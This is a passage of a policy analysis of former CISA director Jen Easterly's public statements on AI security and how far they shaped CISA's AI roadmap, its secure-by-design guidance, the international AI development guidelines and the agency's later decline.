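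Software offers a precedent for voluntary reform too. In 2002, after a series of computer worms had spread through its products, Microsoft stopped work on new Windows features for weeks to train its programmers in security, though no law required it. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites an estimate that worms cost the world economy more than $250 billion, in 2025 dollars, between 1999 and 2004. Microsoft acted only after its customers had suffered, and Easterly's main point was that the world could not wait for similar harm from AI before acting.

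A company that slows down alone also risks losing customers to one that does not. By November 2025 Easterly had largely accepted this argument. "Self-policing isn't enough," she told a futures industry conference, according to FIA's *Easterly* (2025). She gave the same reason as in 2023, that the companies building AI answer to investors. In 2023 she had offered self-regulation as a stopgap, but two and a half years later Congress still had not passed a general AI safety law. Her change of position is reasonable, although six months later she praised AI companies for holding back their best hacking models.

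Easterly had called for "smart regulation" of AI by May 2023, and her later remarks help explain what she meant. She told the futures industry that the problem was "dumb, sloppy regulation" rather than regulation itself. She also disliked overlapping rules. At the House hearing, Representative Andrew Garbarino, the chairman, cited testimony that security staff at financial firms spent 30 to 40 percent of their time on compliance, and Easterly, who had worked in cybersecurity at Morgan Stanley, was sympathetic. In a June 2025 podcast from Just Security, a law and policy site, she complained that the Securities and Exchange Commission had written its own rule on reporting cyber incidents while CISA was working on one.

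She wanted a single federal approach to AI based on levels of risk, and gave the European Union's AI Act and California's SB-53 as models. The European act bans a few uses of AI and puts strict duties on others, such as screening job applicants, while SB-53 mainly requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The California approach is closer to her worry about misuse, because terrorists will not follow rules on how AI may be used.

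Easterly still wanted the software liability and safe harbor she had proposed at Carnegie Mellon. She welcomed the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products that contain software, and hoped it would influence standards worldwide as European privacy law had. Liability could work well for an AI assistant that leaks its user's files, but it would be much harder to apply to misuse. If a criminal used a chatbot to attack a hospital, the hospital would probably not be the chatbot company's customer, and it would have to prove that the chatbot's help made a difference.

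### Using AI to repair old software

Easterly's more hopeful view also goes back to 2023, when she spoke at Vanderbilt about using AI to review code. The week before, she had told Swalwell that optimists were "probably" right to expect strong AI defenses, though she called herself a tech optimist turned realist. After leaving CISA in January 2025, she made AI defenses central to her argument. Friedman (2025), in *Easterly emphasizes power of artificial intelligence for software security*, reported her saying at a Lawfare event that AI could end "cybersecurity" as it exists today.

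She developed the idea that October in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The End of Cybersecurity*. She began with the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment that accidentally crippled the early internet in 1988, and noted that Chinese hackers were still exploiting the same types of flaws. Easterly concluded that America had "a software quality problem" rather than a cybersecurity problem. She blamed the weak incentives she had described at Carnegie Mellon, along with decades-old code that had been too expensive to rewrite, and said AI could make rewriting it affordable.

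That addresses only part of her diagnosis. A company that faces no penalty for bad code has little reason to fix it, even when the fix is cheap, so Easterly also asked government, large companies and investors to change the incentives. Customers could instead use AI to write their own fixes. Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, thought this would improve security but raise questions about whether the fixes were correct and who would be liable for them. It would also shift the work back to customers, which Easterly had campaigned against since her Carnegie Mellon speech.

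By spring 2026, Nguyen writes, Anthropic's Mythos model had discovered thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, quotes security experts Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, who thought that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them. There may not be long to catch up, because CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reported that, by most assessments, China either already had comparable models or would have them in slightly less than a year.

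AI companies have taken on some of the repair work. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Patch the Planet help infrastructure operators and maintainers of open-source software find and fix flaws. An opinion article in CyberScoop argued that the companies were filling a gap left by cuts to CISA and other agencies, and that government should be leading this work. The programs are useful but voluntary, so they depend on companies whose incentives Easterly distrusted.

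Easterly now has a business interest in the subject. In January 2026 she became head of RSAC, which runs one of the world's largest security conferences (Axios, *Former CISA leader Jen Easterly takes helm of RSAC*, 2026). In her opening keynote that March, she praised the audience as "protectors and defenders" (SiliconANGLE, *Bringing the cyber community into the battle against agentic insecurity*, 2026). She had argued in her essay five months earlier that their multibillion-dollar industry existed largely to make up for insecure software. If AI repairs that software as she hopes, many companies that exhibit at her conference will have less to sell.

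## How the statements relate to CISA's work on AI

While Easterly was warning about AI in public, CISA was building an AI program. It extended its secure-by-design guidance to AI in October 2023, published a roadmap for its own AI work and international guidelines for developers that November, and appointed its first chief AI officer in August 2024. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, assigned tasks to the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. CISA would therefore have done some work on AI under any director, and it is harder to tell how much of that work Easterly shaped.

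### Guidance, roadmap and guidelines

CISA published its first secure-by-design principles for software makers in April 2023, then spent months asking companies, nonprofits and individuals what did and didn't work. It released an update that October with 13 other governments. According to Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design*, the update included guidance for manufacturers on measuring the effect of their security work and made clear that the principles also covered AI. The agencies wrote that "fundamental security practices still apply to AI systems and models," though some recommendations might need changes. Lai and Spring had taken the same view in their August blog post.

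The roadmap followed on 14 November. In it CISA (2023) set out five "lines of effort":

1. Use AI in CISA's own work. The agency planned to take stock of its existing AI tools, write rules for staff who use generative AI, and test whether AI could find flaws in government software.
2. Help others adopt secure AI. CISA would write guidance on buying, building and running AI systems, bring AI flaws into the national process for reporting vulnerabilities, and add AI to its Secure by Design program.
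3. Protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI. A new group called JCDC.AI, inside the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, would bring AI companies together with infrastructure operators.
4. Work on AI policy with the rest of the government, foreign partners and the public.
5. Recruit and train staff who understand AI.

The lines of effort covered 24 objectives, few of them specific enough for an outsider to check. CISA proposed to judge the third line partly by its "number of publications and engagements," which would measure the agency's activity but not whether a power company was safer. It admitted that good measures of effectiveness were hard to find and promised better ones in its annual plans.

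On 26 November CISA and Britain's NCSC published the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the two agencies worked with 21 other agencies and ministries and with industry experts. The guidelines have four parts: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

Suppose a company is building an assistant to answer questions from a power utility's engineers. In the design stage, it trains its staff to recognize threats and works out what an attacker might do, such as getting the assistant to reveal the layout of a substation. During development, it checks and documents the models and data it gets from suppliers. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NCSC roll out guidelines for secure AI system development* lists what the agencies wanted in the last two stages. Before release, the company protects the model and plans how to handle an incident.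 Once the engineers are using the assistant, the company monitors it, controls updates and shares what it learns about attacks.

SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated old security advice. Much of the advice was old, but that is a weak criticism when so many software makers had ignored it. A more serious limitation is that the guidelines deal mainly with attacks on AI systems and offer much less against the misuse that Easterly had described at Vanderbilt.

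### The first chief AI officer

Lisa Einstein joined CISA in 2022 to run its advisory committee, became its senior adviser on AI in 2023, and was named chief AI officer in August 2024. Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024) reported that she had helped write the roadmap and run the first AI "tabletop exercise" between government and industry, in which participants talk through their response to an imagined attack. Her new office was supposed to work out how CISA and infrastructure operators could best use AI.

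CISA planned to turn the lessons from the exercises into a playbook for AI incidents by late 2024, and it published the playbook in mid-January 2025, days before Easterly left. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about an attack on an AI system with CISA and one another.

Einstein had also led a test of AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. CISA concluded in the summer of 2024 that the tools worked best as a supplement to existing ones. Less than two years later, Anthropic's Mythos was finding flaws in every major operating system. The test results probably reflected what agencies could buy in 2024, but they were a poor guide to later tools. Easterly's speeches had prepared listeners better for what was coming.

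### What the order required

CISA wrote that the roadmap combined actions "directed by Executive Order 14110" with "additional actions," but it did not mark which objectives were which. Its later FAQ helps separate them by listing CISA's responsibilities under the order, which were to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure and write safety guidance for operators, develop recommendations for "red teaming" AI (having testers attack a system to find its weaknesses), and test AI as a way to find flaws in federal civilian systems. Einstein's test of AI tools was therefore an assignment from the president.

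CISA also listed "advocating that AI systems be secure by design" among these responsibilities. This was CISA's own interpretation of its job, since it had been advocating this before Biden signed the order.

The order cannot have required the October guidance, which came out two weeks earlier. CISA also chose to appoint a chief AI officer. Axios reported that the order required several agencies to appoint one but that CISA was among the few it exempted. Einstein said CISA created the post because AI was important enough to its mission to warrant one.

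The roadmap and the international guidelines are harder to classify. Work on both must have begun before the order, since the roadmap came out 15 days after it and the guidelines, which 23 agencies had to agree on, came out 27 days after it. But federal agencies usually see drafts of an executive order that affects them, so CISA may have had a draft when it wrote the roadmap. The department presented the roadmap as part of carrying out the order. In CISA's *DHS Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas mentioned the order and called the roadmap one element of his department's work.

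### How much Easterly shaped the agenda

The order of events gives some support to both explanations.

| Date | Easterly's statements | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | | The NCSC publishes security principles for machine learning |
| February–March 2023 | Sets out three principles for software makers at Carnegie Mellon | CISA forms an AI working group with the technology industry; the White House publishes its cybersecurity strategy |
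| April 2023 | Compares AI with nuclear weapons | The Department of Homeland Security sets up an AI task force; CISA publishes its secure-by-design principles |
| May 2023 | Calls AI the most powerful weapon of our time; asks developers to slow down | |
| August 2023 | | Lai and Spring argue that AI is a type of software |
| October 2023 | | CISA extends its guidance to AI; Biden signs the order |
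| November 2023 | Urges the world not to repeat "mistakes of speed over safety" | CISA publishes the roadmap, then the guidelines with the NCSC |
| August 2024 | | CISA appoints Einstein |

The strongest evidence for Easterly's influence is the wording of CISA's AI roadmap, which contains the same three principles she had presented at Carnegie Mellon, in the same order. She had asked software makers to take ownership of their customers' security, practice "radical transparency," and have their leaders commit to safe products. Nine months later, CISA used the roadmap to ask AI developers to take "ownership of security outcomes for customers," lead with "radical transparency and accountability," and make secure by design a top business priority.

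CISA also repeated Easterly's history of the internet, software and social media, which she had begun telling in April 2023, in its answers to frequently asked questions. It described a progression "from the creation of the internet to the mass adoption of software," and then to social media, with companies putting speed to market ahead of security each time. It also warned, in a tone close to that of the Vanderbilt speech, that AI would help adversaries inflict "harms that today we can only imagine."

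However, staff usually help write a director's speeches. The same people may have written Easterly's remarks and the agency's documents, in which case the similar wording shows that CISA had a shared message but not that she invented it. Eric Goldstein, who ran the cybersecurity division, co-wrote the *Foreign Affairs* article that preceded the Carnegie Mellon speech. Even so, Easterly chose to make that message the center of her public work, and she could have stopped it if she had disliked it.

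Easterly claims less credit in her own accounts than the wording suggests. When CISA announced Einstein's appointment, she said she was proud of how "our team" had responded to AI over two years and called Einstein "central to that effort." According to Friedman, she said in October 2025 that CISA had created the roadmap to help it "better defend the networks and systems and data that Americans rely on." Officials leaving office often exaggerate their role, so her modesty makes these accounts somewhat more credible, though directors also routinely praise their staff in press releases.

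The release of ChatGPT is the most obvious rival explanation for CISA's work on AI. Easterly told the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in the summer of 2023 that after its release "it's like the world cracked open," according to MeriTalk. Companies were adding language models to many kinds of systems, including critical infrastructure, and CISA could not have ignored this under any director. Its AI working group with the technology industry began in March 2023, shortly before Easterly's first known warning. That April, Mayorkas created the department's AI task force, whose jobs included examining AI and critical infrastructure. CISA promised in the roadmap to coordinate with the task force.

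In its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, the White House also argued for moving the burden of security from users to manufacturers. *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023), an analysis by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, connected the international guidelines to that strategy. The agencies had applied the strategy's argument to AI, writing that people who use AI systems often lack the "visibility and/or expertise" to deal with the risks. Easterly had been making the same argument, as had much of the administration.

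Britain has a good claim to credit for the international guidelines. The NCSC published its machine learning principles in August 2022, before Easterly had said anything substantial about AI, and Lindy Cameron, then its chief executive, argued in June 2023 that developers had to build security into AI from the start. The British government had also just hosted an international summit on AI safety when the guidelines came out. The NCSC announced them as a British development, while Easterly, in the same announcement, described the collaboration as "led by CISA and NCSC." The two agencies probably shared the work, and the British had started earlier on the technical side.

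Easterly's most striking claims are almost absent from the agency's plans. She called AI "the most powerful technology of our lifetimes" in the press release for the roadmap, and she also called it the most powerful weapon of the age. In the roadmap itself, CISA used neither description, did not compare AI to nuclear weapons, and did not ask developers to slow down. This is partly because CISA's job is to protect networks and infrastructure, and the order gave work on chemical and biological weapons to other parts of the department.

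Easterly probably had more influence on how CISA approached AI than on whether it did so. The order and ChatGPT are enough to explain why the agency had an AI program, but not why it treated AI developers as it had treated software makers or created a senior post that nobody required. Her advocacy is the most likely cause of those two decisions, though Goldstein, Einstein and other officials may deserve as much credit.

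### Outside assessments

In December 2023 a House subcommittee held a hearing on the role of CISA and its parent department in securing AI. Ian Swanson, chief executive of the AI security company Protect AI, disagreed with the idea that AI was mostly ordinary software. Swanson (2023) testified that AI brought security challenges that "differ markedly from traditional software development," including data manipulation and tampering with algorithms, and that too few people had the skills to deal with them.

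Swanson's company sold products for these problems, so he had an interest in making them sound distinct. But he was right about data, since a few hundred doctored examples among millions can change a model's behavior. CISA had acknowledged such attacks in the roadmap. Its claim that basic security still applies is compatible with his testimony, as long as the basics do not take up all the money and attention.

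The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, made the clearest official criticism. In December 2024 it reviewed the first assessments of AI risk in critical infrastructure, which the order had required from the agencies responsible for each sector. The agencies had all submitted them, but none had fully measured the level of risk, which requires estimating both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Without such estimates, a government cannot tell whether a chatbot at a water utility or AI that balances the power grid is the more urgent concern. The auditors found that the guidance from CISA's parent department still had gaps after a revision that August, and recommended that the department fix them.

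The agenda also depended on voluntary action, since no AI developer had to follow the October guidance, the international guidelines or the playbook. The companies most likely to follow them were those that already took security seriously. Easterly herself said that competition pushes companies to neglect safety, and voluntary guidance does not remove that pressure.

CISA could reply that it had no power to compel developers. Axios reported in October 2023 that observers saw the secure-by-design guidance as a step toward making manufacturers legally liable for flaws, since a court needs a standard to judge a company against. These points are a reasonable defense of the agency, but a weaker one of Easterly, who had said in October 2022 that CISA did not need more authority. The liability law was never enacted, so the guidance lacked the enforcement that might have made it effective.

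### After January 2025

Easterly left office on 20 January 2025, and President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 the same day. The roadmap, which covered 2023 and 2024, is now marked "ARCHIVE". Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, senior advisers who had led the secure-by-design campaign, resigned in April 2025. Einstein also left in 2025, and by May 2026 CISA had not replaced her, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The agency had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025.

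The program was easy to dismantle because no statute required it. A president can quickly revoke an executive order, and an agency can leave a post vacant without announcing it. By contrast, a statute required CISA's rule on reporting cyber incidents, so Congress would have to pass another statute to end that requirement.

Some of this approach continued after the people behind it had left. The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 has a section on promoting "secure-by-design" AI, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan called for the government to help infrastructure operators protect their AI systems from hackers. That December, CISA joined the NSA, Australia's cyber agency and others in publishing advice on using AI in operational technology, the equipment that runs pumps, power stations and the like. CISA later backed guidance that recommended introducing AI agents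 gradually and under human oversight. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reported that CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department issued voluntary security guidance in October 2026 to the companies developing the most advanced AI.

CISA has nevertheless had a small part in the government's response to AI-assisted hacking. Axios reported that CISA did not get early access to Mythos when other agencies did, and quoted an industry source who described the agency as "at the table, not in the game." A draft executive order that May would have directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with CISA's help, although identifying and warning about such flaws had been CISA's job. By August the government was promoting a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability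 clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought its promises were overblown but said it could help organizations decide what to fix first.

In May 2026, by contrast, Easterly called for the government to empower CISA to work with AI laboratories, software makers and infrastructure operators to "urgently find and fix the most consequential vulnerabilities." JCDC.AI had roughly this purpose, but the role she proposed is larger than the one CISA had under her. Axios noted that some experts doubted how well the agency had protected critical infrastructure even before the cuts, so more staff alone would not resolve that doubt.

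The administration's budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs, but in June the administration promised to fill about 600. In September Nick Andersen, the acting director, said about 250 new hires were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). Andersen blamed the country's exposure on decades of bad decisions and outdated technology and said AI had significantly changed the situation, a diagnosis similar to Easterly's. A former Department of Homeland Security chief information officer told Starks (2026, *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*) that morale had improved under Andersen.

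AI has not regained the place it had in the agency's plans under Easterly. In October, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* that the plan emphasizes supply chain security and mentions AI only briefly. Officials have also left CISA out of public discussion of President Trump's AI task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. On 19 November, Michael LoSapio, security chief of the data company Palantir and Trump's nominee to run CISA, told senators that the agency was one of the few in government with a defensive cyber role. Geller (2026) reported in *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* that LoSapio said little about how to rebuild it.
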